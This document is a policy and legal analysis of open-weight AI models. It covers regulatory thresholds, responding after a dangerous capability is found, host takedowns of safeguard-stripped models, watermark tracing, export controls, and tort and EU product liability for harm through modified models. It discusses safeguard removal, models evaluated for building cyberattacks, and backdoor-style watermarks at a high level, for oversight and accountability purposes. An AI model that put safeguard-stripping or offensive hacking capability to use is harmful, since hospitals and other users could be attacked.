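| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | In force | Above 10²⁵ operations, or chosen by the Commission | Full documentation, testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | The Commission, as above |
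| White House framework | Voluntary | None | Nothing | Nobody |
| California SB 53 | In force | Above 10²⁶ operations | Release report and incident reports; a risk framework if revenue exceeds $500 million | Nobody |
| New York RAISE Act | Begins January 2027 | Above 10²⁶ operations, from large developers | Risk framework and incident reports within 72 hours | Nobody |
| FRONTIER Act | In committee | Above 10²⁶ operations | Release and incident reports; audits for larger companies | The Secretary of Commerce |
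| Chinese service rules | In force | Models behind a public service in mainland China | Little, unless it runs the service or files the model for others | The authorities can stop the service |
| Chinese export controls | Draft, with registration meanwhile | Models using listed technologies not yet public | Register now; later, probably apply for a simplified licence | The commerce ministry |

### A free 100-billion-parameter model

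Suppose a Canadian company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. It publishes the weights under Apache 2.0, charges nothing, and lets people in the EU, the United States and China download them. Training took about six operations per parameter for each token, or 9 × 10²⁴ operations in total.

In the EU, this is a general-purpose model just below the systemic-risk threshold. The company needs a copyright policy and a data summary, but not a European representative. The Commission's count also includes later stages of training and the computing used to generate synthetic training data. If those add more than 10²⁴ operations, or about 11%, the model passes 10²⁵, and the company has to notify the Commission, test for systemic risks and write the full documentation. It should keep a running total from the start, because it can't put together a serious safety assessment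 in the last week.

A model's design can change whether it crosses the threshold. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the estimate counts only those. If this model used 10 billion per token, the total would fall to 9 × 10²³, far below the threshold, though the model might be nearly as capable.

In the United States, the company has no duties under SB 53 or RAISE and would have none under the FRONTIER Act. It would have had to train the model on about 167 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. The White House reviews do not cover the model because its weights are open.

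In China, the company can let people download the files without running a public service. A Chinese firm that builds a chatbot on the model would have to complete the security assessment, and might ask the company for help with the filing. If the company were based in Shanghai instead of Toronto, it would also have to check the export list before uploading anything.

Six months later, the company starts selling a hosted version. It may now lose the EU exemption, so it should prepare the technical documentation and appoint a representative before it takes its first payment. Its legal position in the United States stays the same. If it offers the service to the public in mainland China, it must complete the assessment and filing itself.

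Under the European and American rules, the company could do all this without testing whether a retrained copy of the model could help someone break into a hospital's network.

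## Responding after the weights are public

Suppose a month after the Canadian company publishes its model, a researcher finds that a retrained copy can break into the appointment software many hospitals use. The company can't recall the weights, but it can warn the hospitals. Other organisations can make the model harder to find and more expensive to run, which may give the hospitals time to install a fix.

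GLM-5.3 is the closest real case. Zhipu announced the model in mid-August 2026 and published the weights within weeks. CAISI released its assessment on 17 September, rating GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking, according to Fasano and colleagues. Anthropic published its own tests on 29 September, by which time anyone could have downloaded the weights. In those tests, the model built a working attack in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*).

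| Who can act | Likely speed | What they can do | What happens to copies already downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Hours for a warning, weeks for a corrected model | Alert defenders, change its own hosted service, publish a new version | Nothing, unless their owners choose to switch |
| Host | Hours to days | Remove the files and altered versions, or attach a warning | They still work, and their owners can upload them elsewhere |
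| Cloud provider | Days | Stop offering the model and close abusive accounts | They still exist, but people without suitable hardware have fewer places to run them |
| Government | Weeks to months | Test the model, warn the public, restrict companies that distribute or serve it | They still work, though using or sharing them could become illegal |

### Warnings and corrected versions

A researcher who finds a flaw first has to reach someone at the company, and may hesitate to try. Casper and colleagues note that many open developers welcome outside research and take part in schemes that reward people who report flaws. But some major developers don't consistently offer a legal safe harbour for good-faith testing, and a few hinder it with legal or technical obstacles.

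A researcher who finds a flaw in ordinary software usually waits until the maker has released a fix before publishing the details. This practice doesn't work well for a model with public weights, because no fix will reach every copy. The retraining method stays dangerous for as long as hospitals run the vulnerable software. The company should therefore tell the software's maker privately which flaw the model exploited, and leave the method out of its public notice. It could share the method in confidence with other developers, who need to know whether their own models can do the same.

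The company's model falls below California's threshold, so state law doesn't require an incident report. The company can still report the incident to a body such as AISI or CAISI, which could check whether similar models have the same ability.

Releasing a corrected version helps most when users want the correction. Hospitals would want to replace a model that gave patients bad advice, but an attacker has no reason to replace one that is good at breaking into hospital computer systems. If the new version only refuses more often, someone can remove those refusals too.

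Defenders can also use the model. Zhipu launched OpenVuln, a service that scans code for flaws with GLM-5.3, while access to the model was limited to trusted partners (ChinaTechNews, *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026)). The Canadian company could offer the hospital software's maker a similar service within days.

### Removal by hosts

Hugging Face forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model that doesn't refuse requests doesn't necessarily break that rule, because people also use such models for legitimate work. In early October 2026 the company removed an altered GLM-5.3 that its uploader had labelled as a tool for offensive hacking. But *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) found that the same uploader still offered another altered GLM-5.3 and an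 unrestricted Kimi K3.1 Pro. Hugging Face did not explain why it treated the models differently. If it removed the first one because of its label, an uploader can avoid removal by choosing a blander name.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip the safeguards themselves, but offering the result to everyone is a different matter. That seems right, since most people who want such a model can't make one. A blanket ban would have drawbacks, though. After the July break-in, Hugging Face itself needed a model that would analyse malicious code.

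A takedown also has to cover copies of the model. The security company 10a Labs found in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) that other people repackage each altered model an average of 2.4 times, usually compressing it to run on ordinary computers. One account had published 192 altered models, and deleting them would leave in place the about 1,800 compressed copies that others had made.

Three accounts had made 52% of the compressed copies, so a host could reduce the supply faster by acting on them. But one of the three has converted more than 26,000 models, most of them ordinary, so closing that account would mostly hurt legitimate users.

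Removing a model also works only if people get it from the host that removes it. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended altered models. Of these, 43% mentioned Ollama, a tool for running models locally that has its own library of downloads, and only 14% mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face. A file removed from one library may still be available from the other with a single command.

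### How many altered models circulate

10a Labs counted 12,360 repositories published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026 that were connected with removing models' safeguards. These were 3,471 original altered models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merged models and 178 malicious datasets. To find them, the researchers searched for telltale terms in several languages and crawled everything from 15 prolific uploaders. GPT-5 then sorted the 17,727 results and rejected about 30% as irrelevant.

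Nobody checked the sorting by hand, so the number could be somewhat too high or too low. It also leaves out private copies and other hosts, such as ModelScope. Hugging Face held 2,669,509 public model repositories on 28 February 2026, according to *Learning From the Best* (2026), so altered models made up less than 0.5% of the total.

Other counts differ. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 altered models among more than 700,000, and found that Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5% of them as not suitable for all audiences. Stokel-Walker reports more than 6,500 with the relevant tags in July 2026. These studies used different methods, so comparing their totals can't reveal a trend, but 10a Labs' own monthly figures show an increase. People published about 89 original altered models a month until November 2025, when a new tool automated the work, and about 338 a month afterwards.

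The total is a poor measure of danger because 41% of the entries were models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which are far less capable than GLM-5.3. A single altered copy of a leading model could matter more for hacking than thousands of altered small models.

### Known harms

Small models can do serious damage in other ways, most clearly when people alter image models to make synthetic child sexual abuse material or sexual images of adults who have not consented. On child abuse material, Casper and colleagues draw on work by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks such imagery. *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) describes an investigation that found models on Hugging Face that could produce sexual deepfakes of adults. Casper and colleagues also looked at the technical reports for several image and video models commonly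 used for deepfakes. Only the FLUX and Wan reports mentioned filtering the training data for safety.

There is less evidence of harm from altered text models. 10a Labs classed a quarter of the GitHub applications as explicitly malicious, including tools for committing fraud and writing malware, but an application's existence doesn't show that anyone has used it successfully. Lambert points out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by early October, but this is only mildly reassuring because victims of a break-in rarely learn which model the attacker used.

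### Tracing a modified model

If the hospitals' attackers obtained an altered model under a new name, investigators would want to know where it came from. The signature on the original files doesn't help once someone has changed them. Uploaders often name the original model, and 10a Labs could identify the origin of about 94% of its repositories. Technical tracing matters for the rest, particularly where someone has hidden the origin.

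Before release, a developer can give the model a watermark, a hidden mark that identifies it. Some watermarks steer the model's choice of words as it writes, but anyone who runs an open model can switch off the software that does this. Marks in the weights themselves are harder to remove. The developer can add a faint pattern of noise to the weights or train the model to give an odd reply to a secret input.

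A simple version of the noise method shows why a very faint mark can be detectable. The developer picks a secret list of signs, each +1 or −1, and shifts each of N weights by a tiny amount ε in the direction of its sign. To check a suspect model, the developer multiplies every weight by its sign and adds up the results. In an unmarked model the positive and negative terms mostly cancel, while in a marked one the shifts accumulate. If the weights typically vary by σ, the mark stands out from chance by about:

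ε√N / σ standard deviations

With a billion weights, a shift of only a thousandth of σ comes to about 32 standard deviations, which would essentially never happen by chance.

Casper and colleagues report that watermarks meant to identify a model's output can become undetectable after people make common changes to the model, such as compressing, fine-tuning or merging it. Some noise patterns survive much more modification, but a combination of changes can defeat them. Distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the old one's answers, can also defeat them because the new weights never contained the pattern. Researchers lack a standard test of how well these marks survive several changes in a row.

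The other approach compares two models directly and needs no mark, so it also works on models that are already public. Separately trained models start from different random numbers and end up with largely unrelated weights, while a fine-tuned copy usually stays close to its parent. A statistical test estimates how likely the observed similarity would be if the two models had been trained independently.

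Comparing two models takes little computation, but comparing every model on Hugging Face with every other is impractical, and even a narrower search produces mistakes. Suppose the host checks 1,000 new uploads a day against 100 well-known originals, and one in every 1,000 comparisons gives a false match. Staff would have about 100 false matches to investigate each day. Existing tests are also less reliable for models that are merged from several parents, distilled or deliberately disguised. A host therefore has good reason to investigate a match, but weak grounds for removing the model automatically.

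Developers have shown little public interest in tracing methods. Casper and colleagues found no mention of them in the technical reports for ten popular families of language models or for the image and video models they reviewed. Even a perfect test would identify only the parent model, not who altered it, and it would work only on copies that investigators could obtain.

### Refusal of service by cloud providers

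Cloud providers have the most influence over the largest models, which few people can run at home. A provider that offers the model as a service can withdraw it from every customer at once. It has less control over customers who rent a bare server and load their own files, because it may not look at what they run. It can still close an account after a credible report of an attack.

This does little about small models. Gomes points out that tools such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed models on consumer hardware, without cloud monitoring. Some companies also sell access to models that others might refuse to serve. According to 10a Labs, the AI service Venice.ai commissioned an altered Mistral model and offers it commercially alongside mainstream ones.

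### Governments and export controls

Governments have mostly responded to GLM-5.3 by testing it. Japan's AI safety institute published its evaluation on 30 October, about eleven weeks after Zhipu's announcement, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Also in late October, a report from Irregular, a private security firm, found that the model could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)). Such reports help defenders judge how urgently to act, but they come out too late to be the first warning.

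Export controls are a more forceful option. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, a September analysis for Lawfare, Khawam (2026) argues that they can still work after weights are public, but "only at the right chokepoints". This is plausible, though how useful the controls are depends on how much use of the model passes through those points.

The June order against Anthropic shows how strong a control can be when one company holds the weights. The Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the order was hard to sustain while similar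 abilities were available elsewhere. A similar order about GLM-5.3 would not have disabled any copies already downloaded.

American export rules also exclude information that is already "published", as Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) discuss in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*. Broadly, information is "published" if the public can get it and pass it on freely, which seems to cover weights under a permissive licence.

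That leaves the hosts and cloud firms that connect users to the weights. MacCarthy would enforce a ban on models that fail their review through these companies. For cloud companies, much depends on whether using a model remotely counts as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls that question unsettled, and one of Anthropic's customers has challenged the June order in court. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) warns that if the government wins, it could claim authority over many other cloud services. The government might still struggle to apply that authority to a model anyone can download. Free speech is a further complication, since Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech.

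Washington could also act against the developer. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, expected the administration to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may supply to them. That could make their next model harder to train, but it would not affect the current one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said sanctions are "on the table", according to Lawfare. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations have warned against broad restrictions on open models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) proposes abandoning export controls that don't work and focusing instead on the firms that provide access.

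Khawam's case is therefore strongest for large models that people use through American companies. Controls on those companies would inconvenience attackers who depend on rented servers, but would also cut off defenders who use the same services. They would not affect attackers who run a private copy on their own machines or rent from a company outside American reach.

### What to have ready before release

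The Canadian company could have prepared most of its response in advance. It should publish a contact address in the model card, have someone check it every day, and promise not to sue people who report flaws in good faith. It should also accept reports about altered versions. It can't repair those, but it can pass the reports to their hosts.

The company also needs a written response plan, with contacts at the main hosts, cloud providers and national cybersecurity agencies. The plan should specify what evidence triggers each step. For example, if an attack on hospital software is confirmed, the company should privately warn the software's maker within hours, without waiting to learn whether other models can enable the same attack. Because downloads are anonymous, the company should invite deployers to join a mailing list for urgent notices. It should also keep the data, code and earlier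 versions it would need to build a corrected model.

Finally, one named person, with a deputy, should have the authority to take down the download page and suspend the hosted service without calling a meeting. That person should not be the head of the team that launched the model, who has a reason to hope the report is wrong. Delay matters most for a popular model. At gpt-oss's rate of more than 3 million downloads a month, waiting from Friday evening until Monday morning to decide would allow roughly 250,000 more downloads.

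## Who is liable under existing law

If a warning comes too late and someone gets hurt, a court may have to decide who pays. Neither the United States nor the EU has liability rules specifically for open-weight models, so judges have to apply general rules to a chain of people who may never have met.

Suppose a company publishes a model that it has trained to refer users who ask about large doses of medicine to a doctor. Someone else removes the safeguards and uploads the altered copy. A start-up builds that copy into a health app. A user asks the app how many painkillers she can safely take, follows the answer and suffers liver damage.

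She will probably sue the start-up first, because it chose the model, sold her the app and is easy to find. The modifier may be an anonymous account. The original developer may be the only one of the three that can afford a large award, so it has good reason to work out its liability before it publishes the weights.

### Duty and breach in American law

In the United States, the user's claim would depend mostly on tort law, the rules on compensation for wrongful injury, which state judges have largely developed. Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. To prove negligence, she would have to show that the developer owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a kind of damage the law recognises.

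Duty is probably the easiest of these to prove. Anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has to take reasonable care. Lawfare explains that companies owe this duty to everyone they foreseeably put at risk, and that it does not come from a contract. A developer can therefore owe it to a user it never dealt with.

Judges make exceptions for some ordinary business activities, and have ruled, for example, that car dealers need not check whether customers have valid driving licences. A developer could ask for a similar exception. The AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng has argued that only specific applications should create liability, not the models they are built on. Ramakrishnan calls that position indefensible, but accepts that courts may need to limit the duty because a general-purpose model has so many possible misuses that its developer can't foresee or insure against them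 all.

Giving the model away doesn't remove the duty either, at least in theory. *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (Choi, 2026) traces the belief that free release removes the duty to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that once shielded charities from lawsuits. *Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025) compares free code with donated food. At common law, donors of bad food could not defend themselves on the ground that it was free, though legislatures later created limited safe harbours for them. In practice, as Choi acknowledges, open-source software has long escaped tort liability, partly because of its licence terms and partly because many contributors are unpaid and anonymous. A large company that publishes a model under its own name is much easier to sue than a volunteer programmer.

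To prove a breach, the user has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) gives a well-known but disputed formula, under which conduct is negligent if:

P × L > B

P is the probability of harm, L is the size of the loss, and B is the cost of avoiding the harm. Suppose an extra safety test costs $500,000 and would reduce the chance of a $200 million loss by one percentage point. Skipping the test saves $500,000 but adds $2 million to the expected loss, so a court using this formula would call the decision to skip it careless.

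The calculation is harder if the only effective precaution was to keep the weights private. B then includes everything the public would have lost, such as research and cheaper products. Ramakrishnan sees this as an advantage of negligence, since a court can consider benefits that the developer doesn't earn money from. But it makes the result unpredictable, because two juries could value those benefits very differently.

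A developer might also defend itself by pointing to common practice. In England, under the rule in *Bolam*, a professional who follows a practice accepted by a responsible body of professional opinion is not negligent. American courts generally treat following common practice as evidence of care, but they can still find a whole industry careless. An American jury could therefore hold a developer liable for never testing a retrained copy of its model, even though few others had reported doing so.

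### Whether the modifier breaks the chain

The user must then show that the developer's carelessness caused her injury. If the developer carelessly failed to test a retrained copy, she must show that the test would have changed something, for instance by leading the developer to withhold the model. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that this will often be very difficult, because nobody can trace the cause of an answer through a model's inner workings.

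Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the burden of proof in such cases. When a company fails to give a warning, for example, many judges presume that the injured person would have followed it. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court went further and held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. Judges tend to be most generous to plaintiffs when the evidence of carelessness is strong, so a developer that ignored its own alarming test results would be in a worse position than one that made an honest misjudgement.

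The developer could also argue that its release made no difference, because the start-up could have found a dozen similar models. This marginal-risk argument is weaker in court, because the start-up did use this model and a defendant usually can't escape liability by showing that someone else would have caused the same injury.

The developer's more obvious argument is that the modifier made the model dangerous. A third party's deliberate act can break the chain of causation. But under the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, it doesn't if the likelihood of that act is what made the defendant's conduct negligent. Developers will struggle to argue that they couldn't foresee the removal of safeguards, since it is so common.

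A foreseeable modification doesn't automatically make the developer liable, though, because no known safeguard would have prevented it. The user would then have to argue that publishing the weights at all was unreasonable. That argument is hard to win in a case about painkiller doses, because advice on doses is widely available and a model that knew nothing about medicine would be much less useful.

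Ramakrishnan gives the example of a university that receives a model's weights and fine-tunes them carelessly to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. The university may well be liable, but Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would automatically hold the original developer liable if the developer had no reason to expect carelessness. The start-up in the health-app case is in a similar position to the university, and arguably a worse one, since it chose a model that someone had deliberately made less cautious.

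Many states let a jury divide responsibility by percentage. If the user's losses are $2 million and the jury assigns 70% to the start-up, 20% to the modifier and 10% to the developer, the developer's share is $200,000. In some states, however, each defendant may have to pay the whole award if the others can't. The developer then bears the risk that the start-up goes bankrupt and nobody finds the modifier.

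A developer who blames someone for modifying its model may also need evidence it doesn't have. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* suggests that a developer who blames a user for getting around a model's safeguards would have to prove who the user was and what they did, and possibly that the safeguards were adequate. With open weights, the developer may be able to prove that the model was altered but not who altered it.

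California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm. These defendants may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026). Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) calls the law a simple guardrail to ensure accountability. It would stop the developer, the modifier and the start-up from blaming the model. But it expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people, so they can still blame each other. The user must still prove negligence or another basis for her claim.

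Her liver damage clearly counts as a recoverable injury. If the app had given her bad investment advice, she might have no negligence claim, because American courts impose a duty to avoid purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan argues that courts should extend the duty to cases where a model does something that would be a serious wrong if a person did it, such as defrauding a customer.

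### When a criminal uses the model directly

Now suppose a criminal downloads the altered model and uses it to break into a hospital's appointment system. As a result, a patient misses urgent treatment and suffers lasting harm. The criminal is liable, but the police may never find them, and there is no start-up to sue, so the patient sues the developer.

Whether the developer had a duty to guard against this crime may depend on how dangerous and unusual the model's abilities were. Ramakrishnan imagines one model that teaches a novice enough programming to rob a digital wallet, and another that lets a criminal send malicious emails more efficiently. Holding the developers liable just for releasing these models seems implausible, because the abilities are so ordinary. By contrast, in *United States v. Stevens* (2008), the Florida Supreme Court recognised that an organisation holding anthrax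 had a duty to guard against its theft and use in a killing. A model that can carry out most of a hospital break-in by itself falls between these examples. A developer whose own tests had revealed that ability would find it harder to argue that the crime was unforeseeable.

The patient would find it harder to prove causation than the app's user would. Investigators may not know which model the criminal used, or whether the criminal could have committed the crime without it. If the appointment software had a flaw that the hospital failed to repair, the patient would have better evidence against the software's maker or the hospital, and both are easier to sue.

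A claimant might try to avoid having to prove carelessness by arguing that the release was an "abnormally dangerous activity", a category that carries strict liability and includes blasting with explosives. Courts have generally refused to apply this rule to people who sell or distribute dangerous things rather than use them. They have said, for instance, that guns become dangerous through improper use, not through their sale.

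### Whether a model is a product

American law makes it easier to recover damages for some injuries when a defective product caused them, but courts disagree about whether software is a product. In 2023, a federal judge in California applied product liability to certain features of social media platforms, while a California state judge held that such platforms were not products. In 2025, a Missouri appeals court treated the Lyft ride-hailing app as a product.

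The best-known ruling on a chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that he had become obsessed with chatbots on the Character.AI app and had told them about his suicidal thoughts. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* reports that the company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the product liability claim, arguing in part that the app was software and not a tangible object. On 21 May 2025, the judge allowed the claim to proceed.

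Google was also a defendant in *Garcia*, and the one closest to an upstream model developer. According to Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the claim against Google continued on allegations that it had invented and first built the underlying model, supplied computing infrastructure and taken a substantial part in integrating its models into the app. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* notes that Google had argued that the complaint failed to show such participation. On these allegations, a court could treat Google as the maker of a defective component.

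A developer that only posts weights on Hugging Face has a stronger defence than Google did, because it may not know that the start-up exists. In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), California's Supreme Court refused to hold the maker of a non-defective component liable for a dangerous finished product. But a developer that helps a particular customer fit its open model into an app is in a position closer to Google's.

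The judge in *Garcia* had to assume the allegations were true, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the case and four related ones. The issue is still open, and in May Google asked a court in San Jose to dismiss another suit over a suicide, arguing that product liability is not suited to chatbots' changing outputs, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026).

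Ramakrishnan cites a dozen recent American suits over harm from chatbots. Nine are against OpenAI, including one in which ChatGPT allegedly encouraged a teenager's suicide and another in which it allegedly reinforced a man's delusions before he killed his mother. The others are against Character.AI and xAI. All twelve concern services that the companies ran themselves, not weights that someone else downloaded and altered, so they are some guide to the start-up's position but much less to the developer's.

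Even if a model is a product, product liability applies only if the developer distributed it commercially. The *Restatement* covers companies that give products away to promote another business. It might therefore cover a company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid service, though Ramakrishnan considers this arguable. It almost certainly would not cover a university with no commercial motive. Both could still be liable for ordinary negligence.

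The user would then need to identify a defect. Some courts ask whether a product is less safe than consumers expect. Others weigh its risks against its usefulness, often by asking whether a safer design was practical, which makes the claim very similar to negligence. The health app is fairly clearly defective under the first test, since people expect such an app not to recommend a harmful dose.

The original model is much harder to call defective. Product liability traditionally requires that the product reach the user without substantial change, and the modifier changed the feature that would have protected her. Some states make an exception for foreseeable changes. She could argue that easily removable safeguards are a design defect, but she would probably have to propose a better design. Filtering the training data is the best candidate for dangerous virology, but it doesn't suit her case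 because a health app needs information about painkillers.

### The EU's new product liability rules

European law will soon be clearer about software. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) applies to products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive, which still governs earlier products. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, so the new rules would not normally cover that release, but they could cover an app that contains the model and goes on sale in 2027.

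The new rules impose strict liability, so an injured person must prove that a product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. The directive defines software as a product. According to its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start, this includes AI systems, whether people download them or use them online, but excludes information, such as "the mere source code of software". A developer might argue that a file of weights is just information until someone runs it. That argument seems weak for a model released in a form that people can run immediately, but no court has settled the question.

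The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Posting such software on an open repository does not by itself count as commercial, though a company that supplies a product for free can still be acting commercially. The table applies these rules to some common kinds of release.

| How the developer supplies the model | Whether the directive covers the developer |
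|---|---|
| A university posts it under a permissive licence and earns nothing from it | Almost certainly not |
| A company charges for the weights | Yes |
| A company gives it away in return for personal data, which it uses for advertising | Yes |
| A company gives it away and sells hosted access to the same model | Unclear, but likely if the free release promotes the paid service |
| A hobbyist posts it free under a licence that forbids some uses | Probably not, because the release isn't commercial, even though the licence is too restrictive to count as open source |

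Getting its model free does not in itself entitle the start-up to the exclusion. A company that builds non-commercial free software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software, while the person who gave it away is not. The start-up is therefore liable for defects in any model it downloads from a university and builds into its product. If the original developer acted commercially, the user can also claim against it as the maker of a defective component. Each liable company may have to pay her in full, and the companies can then settle reimbursement among themselves.

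### When the modifier becomes the manufacturer

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially takes on a manufacturer's liability. Product safety rules may define "substantial" for a particular kind of product. If they don't, a change is substantial only if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and it also creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or increases the risk.

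Removing a model's refusals clearly increases the risk, even though it uses far too little computing power for the modifier to count as a developer under the AI Act. But a responsible developer will have considered the removal of safeguards in its risk assessment, so a modifier could argue that its change was foreseen and therefore not substantial. The recitals give a simpler test, which treats a change as substantial if it alters the product's "risk profile". A court would probably prefer that reading, since the other would reward modifiers for choosing carefully tested models. A hobbyist who uploads an altered model without any commercial purpose is not liable as a manufacturer under either reading.

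It is also unclear when a modification is outside the developer's control. Under the directive, a manufacturer controls a modification that it "authorises or consents to", and a permissive licence expressly allows people to alter the model. If that counts as authorisation, the developer could be liable for defects that modifiers introduce. The recitals support the opposite reading, but only for add-on components and services. A manufacturer doesn't consent to those merely by making them technically possible or failing to prohibit them. Permitting every change in advance goes further than failing to prohibit changes, but is still very different from approving a particular one. Until a court decides, a commercial developer can't safely assume that it stops being liable once someone modifies the model.

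A manufacturer also keeps control of a product as long as it can supply updates. An open-weight developer may therefore lose the defence that a safety flaw appeared only after release if it could have published a fix and did not. Under the recitals, a manufacturer is not responsible when an owner fails to install an update the manufacturer has supplied.

That defence will be central to the painkiller case. The developer can argue that its model was safe when it was released and that the modifier introduced any defect. The user's best reply is that the model was defective from the start because its safeguards were so easy to remove. Manufacturers must allow for reasonably foreseeable misuse, but the examples in the recitals are inattentive workers and children, not someone deliberately removing a safety feature.

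### Proof and compensation

A person injured by an AI system usually can't see its logs, tests or training data. Under the directive, once she has enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

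The court also presumes causation if the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect. Finally, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the user need only show that a defect or causal link is likely, without explaining how the model works. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

In the painkiller case, the start-up would have to produce its records of the conversation and any tests it ran before launching the app. If it kept no records, the user may be able to rely on the presumptions instead. The presumptions help her less against the original developer, which can answer with evidence such as tests showing that the unaltered model refers users to a doctor when given the same question.

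Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, or the loss of data that they do not use professionally. Property used solely for work is not covered, and purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not create a claim on their own. The app's user could recover her medical costs and lost income. In the criminal case, the patient could claim for the injury, but the hospital could not use the directive to recover the cost of restoring its records.

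The patient would probably have a stronger case against the maker of the appointment software than against the model's developer. If a security flaw made that software defective, the maker's liability is not reduced because a criminal exploited the flaw. The model may have worked as people expected. Finding software flaws is useful to defenders, so the patient would have to persuade a court that the public was entitled to expect a model that could not find them, or would refuse to.

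### National laws and the abandoned directive

EU countries have to write the directive into their own laws by 9 December 2026. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries, including Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, had prepared drafts. Seven others, including France, had taken only early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had shown no public progress. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive directly against a company, but judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

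The national laws will also differ a little. The directive normally excuses a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence could help the developer of a model with a well-hidden backdoor, but countries may keep laws that remove it, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will do so. Finland and Sweden have also proposed wording that might make the presumptions easier to obtain.

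In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims outside product liability. It would have helped claimants get evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and later did so. Claims based on carelessness therefore still depend on each country's own rules. These include claims by businesses, for purely financial loss, or against a university or hobbyist who published a model non-commercially.

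### Hosts

American hosts of model files would probably rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of material its users post. How far this protects them is uncertain. An injured person could argue that she is suing over a dangerous product, not published speech. A host would have a weaker defense if it also ran the model for customers, because its own computers would then have produced the harmful answer.

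In the EU, a platform that merely connects buyers and sellers has a conditional exemption from liability under the Digital Services Act, which it can lose if it knows that it is storing something illegal and fails to act. Under the new product rules, a marketplace can be liable like a distributor if an average consumer would think that the platform or someone under its control supplied the product. Even then, it is liable only if it fails to identify a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of the injured person's request. These rules are about platforms where consumers buy from traders, so they fit a paid app store better than a free repository of models.

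### What a disclaimer can exclude

The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences offer the model "as is" and disclaim liability for damage. In the United States, such a disclaimer may prevent the start-up from recovering its own losses from the developer, because it accepted the licence by using the model. The disclaimer doesn't bind the app's user, who never agreed to it. The start-up may have put a waiver in its terms of service, but American courts vary in how far they enforce waivers for personal injury and are especially reluctant to excuse gross negligence.

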